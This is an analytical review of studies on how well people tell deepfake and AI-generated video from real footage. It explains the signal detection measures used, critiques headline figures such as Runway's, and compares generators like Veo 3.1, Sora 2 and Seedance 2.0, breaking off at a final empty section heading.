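# Human accuracy at detecting AI-generated and deepfake video

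## How do researchers measure whether people can spot fake video?

Psychologists, computer scientists and communication researchers test how well people can tell real footage from footage altered or made with artificial intelligence (AI). In these experiments, people watch a mixture of real and fake clips and say which are which, and the researchers count the right answers. However, two viewers with the same score can differ in how much they notice, and the choice of which clips to show, or whether to play the sound, can change a result by several percentage points or more.

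Fake video comes in two broad kinds. A deepfake is a real recording altered with AI. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, describe the usual alterations as swapping one person's face for another's or changing a face so that the person seems to say something they never said. In generated video, an AI model makes the whole scene. Text-to-video models work from a written prompt alone, while image-to-video models also get a starting picture, often a frame of real footage, and set it in motion. OpenAI's Sora generates video from prompts or images. Google's equivalent is Veo, whose third version also produces matching sound, including lip-synced speech.

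Many people call both face swaps and fully generated clips "deepfakes", but it is useful to keep the word for face swaps because the two kinds of video tend to have errors in different places. A face swap keeps the real body and room, so any visible error is likely to be in or around the face, whereas errors in a generated clip can appear anywhere. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one clip in which a stick turns into two sticks while a balloon bursts nearby, and another in which a tennis ball changes from green to brown.

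### How a study runs

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of recent work. The researchers wrote prompts for everyday scenes involving health, the environment and entertainment, and made clips with three commercial generators, Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. They screened the clips for realism and relevance, then looked for public footage of the same kinds of scene. They tested 58 candidate clips on a pilot group of 100 people and used the answers to help choose 21 matched pairs.

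Other teams start from real clips. Shi and colleagues took 40, half physics demonstrations and half professional stock footage, and gave Veo 3.1 a frame from each with a description of the event. A fake made this way shares its objects and visual style with the original, so viewers cannot identify it by its subject matter. Researchers can also collect existing fakes. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) used ten deepfakes of public figures from YouTube and similar sources. Collected fakes are closer to what circulates, but researchers often cannot tell which software produced them.

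Researchers also try to remove clues that have nothing to do with realism. If every fake lasted eight seconds and every real clip twenty, viewers could tell them apart by length alone. Shi and colleagues trimmed their clips to five seconds, cropped them to one size and kept generator marks out of view. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, used the same resolution for all clips and chose real footage about as long as the fakes, eight to twelve seconds.

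Xue and colleagues recruited US adults through an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and race. They excluded 85 of 1,058 responses because of video-loading trouble, suspected bots or duplication. Each of the remaining 973 people watched nine fake and nine real clips in random order, but never both clips from a matched pair. The clips were silent and played on a loop. After each one, participants chose "AI-generated" or "human-made" and rated their certainty from 0 to 100%.

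Testing many viewers does not make up for using few clips. Sarfraz and colleagues had 87 people judge 18 fakes, which left two clips for each combination of technique and theme. They also used Veo 3 for text-to-video and other companies' models for the other techniques. Their ranking of techniques therefore partly reflects which generators and clips they happened to use.

### Single clips, pairs and unwarned viewers

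In most studies, participants watch one clip at a time and judge whether it is real. Some studies allow only "real" or "fake" as answers, while others offer a scale. Groh and colleagues used a slider that ran from full confidence that the clip was not a deepfake to full confidence that it was, with an undecided midpoint. They counted an answer as correct only if it fell on the side of the midpoint that matched the clip. About 5% of the answers from their recruited viewers were exactly at the midpoint and counted as errors, so the score is a little lower than if those viewers had been forced to guess.

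In the pair task, people see a real clip and a fake one and pick the fake. Groh and colleagues also ran this task, using 56 deepfakes, each shown beside the recording it came from. Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Synthetic?*, used generated clips and sound, and showed 36 people the two clips in each pair one after the other. A tendency to answer "real" has little effect on the results, because viewers know that one of the two clips is fake. But people scrolling through a feed don't have the original for comparison, and Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, object to pair tasks because people don't face such a test in real life. Groh and colleagues used different clips and different viewers for their two tasks, so the difference between the results does not measure the effect of pairing.

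Both tasks tell people to look for fakes, and that instruction changes how they watch. Shi and colleagues tracked the eyes of 40 people who first watched clips in order to describe them, and then watched other clips in order to judge whether AI had made them. With AI-generated clips, the people who were judging moved their eyes in longer jumps and rested for less time on each spot. (Describing always came before judging, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference.)

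Some researchers therefore hold back the warning. Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Misinformation*, told 2,016 people that they would be rating communication styles and showed each of them two ten-second clips. Only afterwards did they explain deepfakes and ask which clips were fake. Participants therefore watched the clips naturally, but judged them from memory and after a warning. The study had no group that was warned before viewing. It compared its participants with those of an earlier study, so any difference could come from the people or the clips as easily as from the warning. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, instead asked unwarned viewers only whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. Some people will find something odd in any set of clips, so this method needs a comparison group that sees only real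 ones.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

The hit rate is the share of fake clips that viewers call fake. The false-alarm rate is the share of real clips that they call fake. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of fake and real clips judged correctly, or 0.5 + (hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2, as given in a University of Birmingham teaching note. Guessing gives 50%. If a study shows as many fakes as real clips, balanced accuracy equals the percentage of right answers. Otherwise, the two figures can differ. Someone who answers "real" to everything in a set of 90 real clips and 10 fakes is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

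Readers often need to convert published figures because studies define and report errors differently. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "true positive" for a real clip that viewers call real, so its "false positive" is a fake that they call real. Shi and colleagues report rates of 18.1% and 15.5% for their two kinds of error. These add up to the total error rate, so they are shares of all answers. Because half the clips were fake, the error rates for each kind of clip are twice as high, about 36% and 31%.

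Accuracy also depends on both how well a person can tell two states of the world apart and how cautiously they set the bar for responding, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every clip gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, that this impression varies from clip to clip, and that it is stronger on average for fakes. The viewer calls a clip fake when the impression passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from fake and real clips. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages.

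d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas of this kind for three popular types of task.

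Take two invented viewers, each of whom judges 100 fake and 100 real clips.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | 40% | 20% | 60% | −0.25 | −0.84 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Viewer B | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 0 |

Each gets 120 clips right out of 200. Viewer A separates fake from real slightly better but leans toward "real", which is what the positive c means, and pays for it in missed fakes. With the same d′ and no leaning, A would score about 62%. Viewer B has no leaning at all. (Had the researchers treated real clips as the thing to detect, the sign of c would flip.)

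Calculating the criterion can be useful even when a paper does not report it. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers on average said "AI" to about 57% of the fakes and 36% of the real clips. That gives a c of roughly 0.09, a very slight lean toward "real", although the paper concludes that viewers were biased toward assuming that AI had made the clips.

The formulas give no finite score for a viewer who catches every fake, because the hit rate is 100% and z(100%) is infinite. Xue and colleagues apply the usual correction, adding a half to the number of hits and one to the number of clips, so that nine out of nine becomes 95%. A perfect viewer in their study therefore gets a d′ of 3.29. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that viewers' impressions of real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that their viewers' ratings did not, and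 used the area under the curve (AUC) instead. AUC is the chance that a viewer rates a randomly chosen fake as more fake-looking than a randomly chosen real clip, with ties counting as half.

Researchers can use d′ to compare results across tasks. Consider a viewer with no leaning towards "real" or "fake" and a d′ of 0.66, the average that Xue and colleagues found. On single clips, the viewer's cut-off lies halfway between the averages for real and fake clips, 0.33 standard deviations from each, and the viewer gets about 63% right. On pairs, the viewer compares two impressions and picks the more suspicious clip. The average gap is still 0.66, but both impressions vary randomly, so the spread of their difference is √2, or about 1.41, times that of a single impression. Dividing 0.66 by 1.41 gives 0.47, and 68% of the bell curve lies below that point. A score of 68% on pairs therefore reflects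 the same ability as 63% on single clips.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' data show nearly the same gap. Their viewers had a balanced accuracy of 63% and an average AUC of 0.67, which in effect predicts that they would pick the fake from a pair 67% of the time. This estimate assumes that viewers' impressions of the two videos are independent. When a fake plays next to its own original, viewers can compare them directly, so the advantage of pairs may be larger.

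### The baseline for a perfect fake

The hit rate is the share of fake clips that viewers call fake. Its baseline should be the viewers' false-alarm rate, which is the share of real clips they call fake (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, *DF26*, 2026). Reports often give the hit rate alone and compare it with 50% instead. If a generator's clips looked exactly like real footage, viewers who call 20% of real clips fake would also call 20% of the generated clips fake.

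Viewer A's hit rate of 40% shows some ability to spot fakes, even though it is below 50%, because it is double the 20% that a perfect fake would get. A hit rate above 50% can also overstate a viewer's ability. Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers recognised 61% of the nature clips that AI had extended beyond the original frame (outpainting), but they also took about 52% of the real nature clips for AI, a margin of nine points. These comparisons assume that the real clips resemble the fakes in subject and quality. The false alarm rate on grainy archive film, for example, is a poor baseline for the hit rate on glossy generated scenery.

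### Design choices that move a score

The choice of fakes probably matters most. Sarfraz and colleagues had designers make several candidates for each condition and kept the best. Korshunov and Marcel, in *Deepfake detection* (2020), picked 60 deepfakes and 60 originals by hand from a much larger collection. Groh and colleagues drew 50 of their single clips at random. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite Korshunov and Marcel's finding that viewers detected 71% of the deepfakes graded "easy" and 25% of those graded "very difficult". Average accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many easy and difficult fakes the researchers include.

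Sound seems to help people spot fake video. Cooke and colleagues tested the same 30 clips with and without sound, and accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. The two results are not fully comparable, because viewers with sound chose among four answers (either the picture or the voice could be fake), while viewers without sound chose between two. Many studies mute all clips, which keeps them comparable when only some generators produce sound, but may underestimate people's accuracy.

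Viewers have more chances to notice an error when a clip is longer or can be replayed. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work showing that performance varied with video length. Sarfraz and colleagues allowed unlimited replays and Shykula and colleagues allowed ten, while Cooke and colleagues allowed replays but kept reminding people to move at their normal browsing speed. In Groh and colleagues' data, accuracy fell by about one percentage point for every ten additional seconds people took to respond, probably because harder clips take longer to judge. When the researchers gave a randomly chosen group of people viewing pairs of clips more time to reflect, they found no significant effect.

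Telling viewers the share of fakes mainly affects how readily they answer "real" or "fake". Groh and colleagues told viewers "Half are deepfakes, half are not", which invites them to split their answers evenly. Their recruited viewers still said "real" more often than "fake", though they grew readier to say "fake" with each clip they saw. They caught more deepfakes but also mislabeled more real clips, so their overall accuracy did not change. Neither Sarfraz and colleagues nor Cooke and colleagues told viewers the share, which is closer to what people face online.

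Finally, measured accuracy depends on who takes part. On the same single clips, the viewers Groh and colleagues recruited were right 66% of the time. Those who found the website on their own were right 69% of the time, or 72% if they stayed for at least ten clips. People who seek out a deepfake quiz and keep going are presumably more interested in the problem than most. Older people did worse in Cooke and colleagues' study, so student samples, such as the 1,901 undergraduates (average age 20) that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested, may do better than the public would.

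## How often do people tell fake video from real?

Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total, in a meta-analysis called *As good as chance*. They use "deepfake" for AI-made pictures, sound and text as well as video. Average accuracy was 57.3% across the 26 results for video and 55.5% across all media.

The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on video runs from 47.8% to 66.6%. Diel and colleagues describe people's performance as at chance level because the interval includes 50%. But this only means that the data can't rule out a true average of 50%, and they can't rule out 65% either.

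The interval is so wide because results vary greatly between studies, not because too few people took part. Ten thousand independent answers would be enough to estimate a single percentage to within about one point. An interval of more than nine points either side, from 26 results, implies that the results have a standard deviation of very roughly 24 points (if each counts about equally). About a third of them would then be below 33% or above 81%. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) covers eight earlier video studies with a similar spread. People in those studies caught between 23% and 87% of the deepfakes, although their accuracy on real clips varied only from 75% to 88%. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and also found that accuracy varied widely. The average is therefore a poor guide to how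 well people will do on any particular kind of fake.

In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 51 experiments on still pictures of faces. Their average was 56.1%, slightly lower than the video figure, but they reached the opposite conclusion, that people do better than chance.

Diel and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.64, which they interpret as a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, "worse than chance". Treating 0.64 as plain odds gives 39% (0.64 ÷ 1.64), but an odds ratio compares two sets of odds, so you can't convert it to a percentage without knowing one of them.

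### Where the 24.5% figure comes from

Some companies attribute a much lower figure to the same meta-analysis. Ceartas' *Deepfake Detection Benchmark (Quarterly)* gives human accuracy as 57% on video in general and 25% on high-quality video fakes, citing the 56 papers for both. This can't be right as stated, because Diel and colleagues only included studies of high-quality deepfakes, so their 57% is already the figure for high-quality fakes.

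The lower number almost certainly comes from Korshunov and Marcel's *Deepfake detection*, where viewers recognized 24.5% of the hand-picked "very difficult" deepfakes as fake. That category had 12 clips, each judged by about 19 people, so the figure is based on about 220 answers. Viewers could also answer "I do not know", which did not count as spotting the fake.

The same viewers correctly identified 82.2% of the original clips as real, so they called at most 17.8% of them fake. They called even the hardest deepfakes fake slightly more often than that. Over all 120 clips, their AUC was 0.87, higher than that of any algorithm the researchers tested.

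The mistake also appears in academic papers. Sarfraz and colleagues write that "meta-analyses" show good deepfakes confusing people 75.5% of the time, but they cite only one study, by Korshunov and Marcel. The figure is the same result stated as an error rate.

### Older deepfakes: from 51% to 87%

Cooke and colleagues tested 1,276 people in North America on images, sound and video. Overall accuracy was 51.2%, with 50.7% on silent video and 54.5% on video with sound. All the fakes came from tools available before 2024. The fake videos were face swaps, computer-generated talking heads and clips with altered lip movements, made with free programs such as DeepFaceLab and commercial services such as Synthesia.

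Across all media, these viewers recognised 38.8% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 35.4% of the real items, which gives a d′ of only about 0.1. Their 54.5% accuracy on video with sound may be better than it looks, because they chose among four answers. If only the exact answer counted as correct, guessing would give 25%.

Viewers did far better in the five experiments reported in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024). Most clips were speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the fakes, software had altered the speaker's lips to fit words he never said. In the first experiment, 501 recruited people knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one. With both picture and sound, they recognised 87% of the deepfakes and 85% of the real speeches.

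In the second experiment, 302 people received no feedback, did not know the proportion of fakes and saw improved deepfakes. They correctly identified 86% of the real speeches, 83% of the deepfakes in which an actor imitated the president's voice and 72% of those in which software did. Feedback therefore probably explains little of the difference from Cooke and colleagues' results.

People were more accurate when they could hear the speech. In the first experiment, accuracy was 86% for video with sound and no subtitles, 81% for sound alone and 64% for silent video. Much of what people noticed seems to have been the voice. In another experiment, 206 people heard real speeches in either the president's own voice or an actor's, and they could tell which about 80% of the time. When all the fakes used synthetic voices, accuracy fell to 65% for sound alone and 74% for video with sound.

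But sound can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, which is still 13 points on silent video. The speakers probably matter too. Most Americans have watched Biden and Trump for years and know how they move and talk, whereas Cooke and colleagues chose clips with few contextual clues, such as interviews from less well-known foreign sources. Some were in languages the viewers did not speak, which lowered accuracy on video with sound from 56.5% to 52%. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, which also used deepfakes of public figures, had results closer to those for the presidents. Its 195 participants recognised 72% of the fakes and 79% of the real clips.

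Cooke and colleagues also had their viewers judge clips at browsing speed, and they suspect this is why their results are lower than other researchers'. That is plausible, but they did not test it by showing the same clips at a slower pace.

There is better evidence that people report more fakes when they are asked about them. In the last of the 2024 experiments, Groh and colleagues showed 200 people the speeches with synthetic voices and asked only what came to mind. People voiced suspicion about 32% of the deepfakes with picture and sound, and about 6% of the real ones. Viewers who knew they were looking for fakes had caught 72% of such deepfakes.

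Pehlivanoglu and colleagues published their study in January 2026, but their clips came from the same Facebook collection that Korshunov and Marcel used in 2020. The students watched ten-second clips of unfamiliar people talking. They recognised 50% of the deepfakes and 75% of the real clips. Their overall accuracy was 63%, compared with 49% and 39% for the two algorithms tested. The better algorithm labelled nearly everything fake, including 86% of the real clips. Both algorithms were older and had not been trained on this collection, so the comparison is weak evidence about current detection software. The order was reversed for still pictures of faces, where the best algorithm scored 97% and people scored 49%.

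### Clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3

All of those video fakes show someone talking, but Xue and colleagues used Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney to generate clips of scenes such as cooking or melting glaciers. In November 2025, their viewers correctly judged 61.5% of the generated clips and 63.5% of the real ones, or 62.5% overall. They showed almost no bias toward either answer (c = 0.02).

Their average d′ of 0.66 nearly matches the 0.67 implied by the percentages for Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' students, so the two groups separated fake from real about equally well. The students missed more fakes because they were more inclined to answer "real".

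Xue and colleagues also asked people beforehand how well they would do. On average they expected to get 62% right, which is almost exactly what they got. They were less accurate about how they compared with other people. Asked to place themselves among 100 American adults, they put themselves at about the 63rd percentile on average, 12.8 points above their actual average rank in the study. (People who join online research panels may really be better at this than the average American, in which case the overconfidence is smaller.)

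Xue and colleagues split the viewers into four groups by score. The lowest group expected to get 59% right but got 45%, while the highest expected 64% and got 82%. The researchers compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least able people overrate themselves the most.

But luck could produce much of this pattern, because each person judged only 18 clips. If every viewer had a true accuracy of 62.5%, the standard deviation of their scores would still be about 11 points; it was actually 13.7. Comparing the squares of these two figures suggests that luck accounted for roughly 70% of the variance in scores. The people in the lowest group were therefore partly unlucky. On a longer test they would probably score nearer 57% than 45%, so their guess of 59% looks quite reasonable. Luck doesn't explain the 12.8 points, however, because good and bad luck cancel out across the sample.

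People who were surer about individual clips than their accuracy justified were more likely to judge clips human-made and more willing to share them, although this correlation does not show that certainty causes sharing.

Sarfraz and colleagues found much bigger differences between kinds of generated video. Their viewers identified 79% of the image-to-video clips as fake, but only 43% of the text-to-video clips. They recognised only 64% of the real clips and mistook the other 36% for fakes, so they would be expected to flag 36% of fakes that looked exactly like real video. The 43% is above that baseline, although it is below the 50% expected from guessing.

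| Technique | Generator | Clips called AI | Points above 36% | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video | LTX Video | 79% | 43 | 1.16 |
| Outpainting | Wan VACE | 49% | 13 | 0.33 |
| Text-to-video | Veo 3 | 43% | 7 | 0.18 |

Viewers did slightly better than chance on the text-to-video clips, but seven points is a small margin with only six clips. The margin also seems to come from the clips that imitated film scenes. Viewers caught 55% of those Veo 3 clips, so they must have caught about 37% of the ones showing history or nature, which is hardly more than the share of real footage they called AI.

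### Runway's test of its own generator

Clips made from a starting picture can be harder to spot than the 79% for image-to-video suggests. In *The Turing Reel* (January 2026), Runway tested its own video generator, Gen-4.5, by giving it the first frames of stock clips. It generated each video once, without choosing the best of several attempts, and cut the real and generated clips to five seconds. Each of 1,043 people judged ten real and ten generated clips. They were right 57.1% of the time, recognising 56.1% of the generated clips and 58.0% of the real ones. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36, well below the 1.16 for LTX Video, which also generated clips from a starting picture.

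Runway's main result is that over 90% of participants "could not reliably distinguish" its clips from real video. In its introduction, Runway puts this more bluntly, writing, "Less than 10% could tell the difference." Both claims are based on the finding that only 99 participants (9.5%) got at least 15 of the 20 clips right.

Someone who is only guessing scores 15 or more about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is decent evidence that a person can see some difference, but a lower score is not evidence that they can't. The table shows how often viewers with different true accuracies would reach 15, assuming each clip is an independent trial.

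| True accuracy | Chance of getting at least 15 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% |
| 57.1% (the average in this test) | 8% |
| 65% | 25% |
| 75% | 62% |
| 85% | 93% |

A viewer whose true accuracy is 65% would fail Runway's 20-clip test three times out of four, and Runway would then count them as unable to tell real video from fake. With 100 clips, the same statistical standard would require 59 right answers, and this viewer would pass about 91% of the time.

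If everyone in the study had been guessing, about 22 people would have passed. If everyone had been exactly 57.1% accurate, about 83 would have. The actual number was 99, close to the second figure, and a few somewhat better viewers would explain the difference. The data therefore fit a population in which most people do slightly better than guessing, and don't suggest that a tenth of people can tell fake video from real while the rest can't.

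Viewers' similar accuracy on real and generated clips shows only that they did not lean toward one answer. Runway takes it as a sign that they had "no systematic detection strategy", but a viewer who got 90% of both kinds right would show the same pattern.

Accuracy depended on what the clips showed, ranging from 58% to 65% for faces, hands and human actions and from 45% to 47% for animals and architecture. Runway calls the lower range below chance. If those figures cover only generated clips, viewers still labeled these clips as generated slightly more often than they did real clips (42%). If the figures cover both real and generated clips, the generated animals and buildings looked more real to viewers than the stock footage did.

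Runway has a commercial interest in the claim that people can't tell its clips from real footage, since it released Gen-4.5's image-to-video feature in the same week. The test seems reasonably fair, and Runway generated each clip only once, which was stricter than the approach of Xue and colleagues or Sarfraz and colleagues, who selected their clips. The 57.1% figure is therefore more useful than the headline, although it comes from the company's own summary of its product.

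## Does accuracy fall toward chance as video generators improve?

Comparing published results by date doesn't by itself show whether accuracy is falling, because the clips, the viewers, the task and the way researchers chose the clips also changed between studies. Diel and colleagues' average for video in 2024 was 57.3%, while Xue and colleagues' viewers scored 62.5% on newer clips in late 2025, but this doesn't mean that people are getting better at spotting fakes.

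Results also differ between studies of generators of about the same age. Viewers were 52.4% accurate in *Seeing is no longer Believing*, a student project by Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues (2026) that mixed real clips with silent clips from Google's and OpenAI's generators. Runway measured 57.1% accuracy with its own generator. In the student project, human faces were the hardest of four categories (48.2%) and crowds the easiest (61.9%), but Runway's viewers did better on people than on animals or buildings.

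Detection rates for Wan 2.2, an open-source generator from Alibaba, differed widely between two 2026 studies. Both had it continue from the first frame of real recordings. Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study recognised 34% of the generated clips as fake, while reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recognised about 67%. The two groups wrongly judged nearly the same share of real clips to be fake (24% and 23%), so one group was not simply more suspicious than the other. But the first study showed people talking and the second showed wars and disasters, and the viewers and procedures also differed.

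A 33-point gap in accuracy for one generator could hide almost any trend over time. Comparisons within a single study are stronger because the same people judge all the clips under the same conditions.

### New generators against existing deepfakes

Shykula and colleagues published such a comparison in September 2026. Their collection, DF26, contains clips made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Each clip shows one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The researchers mixed these with clips from two collections of deepfakes, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, in which software had swapped or animated a real person's face.

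In each session, a volunteer judged 30 silent five-second clips, five real and five fake from each collection. Most volunteers were students at technical universities. The researchers collected 232 sessions but did not record who took part. They estimate from the timing of the sessions that 118 people took part, averaging about two sessions each.

| Collection | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
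|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% | 0.77 |
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 75.0% | 1.35 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 71.3% | 1.13 |

These d′ values come from pooling all viewers' answers, which usually gives a slightly lower figure than averaging each viewer's own d′.

Viewers did about equally well on the three sets of real clips, so the difference comes almost entirely from the fakes. The new ones were clearly harder to spot, but accuracy did not fall to chance, despite the paper's title, which ends "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The paper describes 52.6% as "barely above chance", but the same viewers called only 24% of the real clips fake. They were more than twice as likely to say "fake" to a generated clip as to a real one. Their d′ is even a little higher than the 0.66 of Xue and colleagues' viewers. (The paper's counts for individual generators add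 up to 588 right answers out of 1,151, or 51.1%, which would lower the d′ to 0.73.)

It is less clear how much of the drop is due to newer technology, because the collections contain different kinds of fake. Face swaps come from eight of the 22 sources in CelebDF++, and viewers caught about 59% of them. They caught 83% of the clips from the other 14 sources, which mostly animate a face to follow another person's movements or a voice recording. Viewers caught the DF26 fakes only about six percentage points less often than the CelebDF++ face swaps.

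Some old face swaps were as hard to spot as new generated video. Viewers recognised 47.6% of the fakes from Celeb-DF v2, a collection published in 2020, and 47.5% of those from Veo 3.1. They did slightly worse on face swaps made with HifiFace (42%) and InSwapper (43%), although each of these figures is based on fewer than 50 judgments.

Detection accuracy depends on the footage as well as the software. Both deepfake collections include clips made with LivePortrait, a program that animates faces. Viewers caught 94% of these clips in CelebDF++ but only 77% in DeepSpeak v2.

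### Newer and higher-rated generators are not always harder

The average for DF26 also combines very different results. The table's quality ratings come from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, and apply only to text-to-video. The d′ values use the 24.0% false-alarm rate for DF26's real clips.

| Generator | Method | Released | Quality rating | Fakes recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
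| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text-to-video | Jan 2026 | 1,221 | 76.5% | 1.43 |
| Wan 2.6 | Text-to-video | Dec 2025 | 1,185 | 75.2% | 1.39 |
| Kling 3.0 | Text-to-video | Feb 2026 | 1,212 | 58.5% | 0.92 |
| Wan 2.2 | Text-to-video | Jul 2025 | 1,106 | 52.1% | 0.76 |
| Veo 3.1 | Text-to-video | Jan 2026 | 1,213 | 47.5% | 0.64 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Image-to-video | Nov 2025 | – | 46.0% | 0.61 |
| LTX 2.3 | Text-to-video | Mar 2026 | 1,120 | 45.4% | 0.59 |
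| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text-to-video | Nov 2025 | 1,016 | 42.7% | 0.52 |
| Wan 2.2 | Image-to-video | Jul 2025 | – | 33.6% | 0.28 |
| LTX 2.3 | Image-to-video | Mar 2026 | – | 25.2% | 0.04 |

Each row is based on roughly 100 to 130 judgments, so its margin of error is about nine points either way. Neighbouring rows are too close to rank, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is much too large for sampling error to explain.

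Viewers spotted Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6 clips about as easily as the deepfakes in CelebDF++. But they called only 25.2% of LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips fake, almost exactly the share of real clips they called fake. This is the only result in DF26 that looks like chance, but with 107 judgments the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 34%. Viewers may therefore have had a slight ability to spot these clips that the test was too small to detect.

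The quality ratings are a poor guide to which clips fool people. Among the text-to-video results, viewers recognised clips from the highest-rated generator as AI-generated most often and clips from the lowest-rated one least often. The ratings come from people choosing between pairs of clips, and one possible explanation is that they prefer sharp, attractive pictures. Such clips could look out of place among the real recordings in DF26, which include webcam videos and vlogs.

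Accuracy doesn't decline with generator release date either, although the dates span only eight months. Wan is the only generator in DF26 with both an older and a newer version, and viewers recognised 52% of the older version's text-to-video clips as AI-generated, compared with 75% of the newer version's. The researchers made the newer clips through a commercial platform and left out official statements, so the comparison isn't perfect. But the result goes against the idea that each new version is harder to spot than the last.

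### Crisis scenes

Liang and colleagues' study, from August 2026, is much larger. They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and gave nine generators the first frame of each, along with a written prompt. Twenty students judged the clips as "real", "generated" or "uncertain", with three students per clip. They recognised 60.3% of the generated clips, and called 22.8% of the real ones generated.

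On average, the reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from the four open-source generators as AI-generated, but 52.9% of those from the five commercial ones. They did worst on Kling (45.1%) and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 (40.7%). The Seedance rate corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, compared with about 1.2 for the open-source average. Seedance produced clips for only about five-sixths of the scenes, so its set may have been slightly easier or harder than the others.

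All 20 reviewers recognised more of the open-source clips than of the commercial ones, by a median of 15.7 points, so the difference doesn't depend on a few unusual reviewers. Leaving out any one reviewer did not change the order of the nine generators.

In DF26, however, viewers recognised more of the fakes from commercial generators (65%) than from open-source ones (47%), counting only text-to-video clips. Commercial generators' fakes are therefore not harder to spot in general, and which group's are harder seems to depend on what the clips show and which generators the researchers include. Automatic quality scores don't explain the difference in the crisis study. LTX and Seedance 2.0 had the same combined score, but reviewers recognised 65% of LTX's clips as fake and 41% of Seedance's.

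The reviewers' overall accuracy is a poor estimate of the public's. Each reviewer made nearly 2,700 judgments, whereas Xue and colleagues' viewers made 18. The reviewers could also look at a sheet of 16 frames from each clip, which makes it easier to notice an object changing shape. Almost 90% of the clips were generated. Each real clip opened on the same frame as its nine imitations, so a reviewer who remembered seeing two different continuations of one frame would know that at least one was fake.

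Reviewers also varied widely in how readily they called clips fake. They correctly identified between 19% and 88% of the generated clips, and between 14% and 93% of the real ones. The study is therefore better evidence of which of these generators produce clips that are harder to spot than of how often an ordinary viewer would spot them.

Some clips were also more convincing than the average accuracy suggests. Liang and colleagues took the clips that all three reviewers had called real and showed them to two more people. Both also called 633 of them real, which is 3.9% of all the generated clips in the study. For Seedance 2.0, the share was 10%. Someone who wants to deceive people can make ten clips and post the most convincing one.

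### Close-ups with sound

People did far better than this on recent generators in one study, *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It used ASMR videos, which are close-up recordings of activities such as cutting, tapping or brushing that people watch for their soothing sounds. Ten people judged real clips and generated imitations, with sound where it was available. In the latest version of the paper, they were right 81% of the time for Veo 3.1 Fast, 91% for Sora 2, and 89% on average across seven generators.

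These clips probably give viewers more to notice. A knife cutting through fruit, seen very close up, has to look and sound right. In one Sora 2 clip a tomato keeps its shape after being sliced, and in another the knife cuts into the person's hand. Sora 2 also often produced human speech instead of the sound of the activity.

The exact percentages are open to doubt for several reasons. The ten annotators included researchers who work on video generation. All the results are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests only about 80 judgments per generator. Some of the Sora 2 clips also had a visible watermark, and one AI model's accuracy on Sora 2 clips fell from 95% to 53% when the researchers removed the watermark. If the annotators saw the marked versions, the watermark may partly explain the 91%, but it can't explain the similar scores for several other generators.

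The paper also reports an F1 score of 64, which combines the share of fakes that people caught with the share of their "fake" answers that were right. If half the clips were fake, an accuracy of 81% would require an F1 score of at least 77. Either one of the figures is wrong or most of the clips were real, in which case people could have scored above 50% by always answering "real".

I would not rely on 89% as an estimate, but if viewers were nearly guessing, errors this size would be unlikely to produce such high scores for every generator.

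### Starting from a real frame

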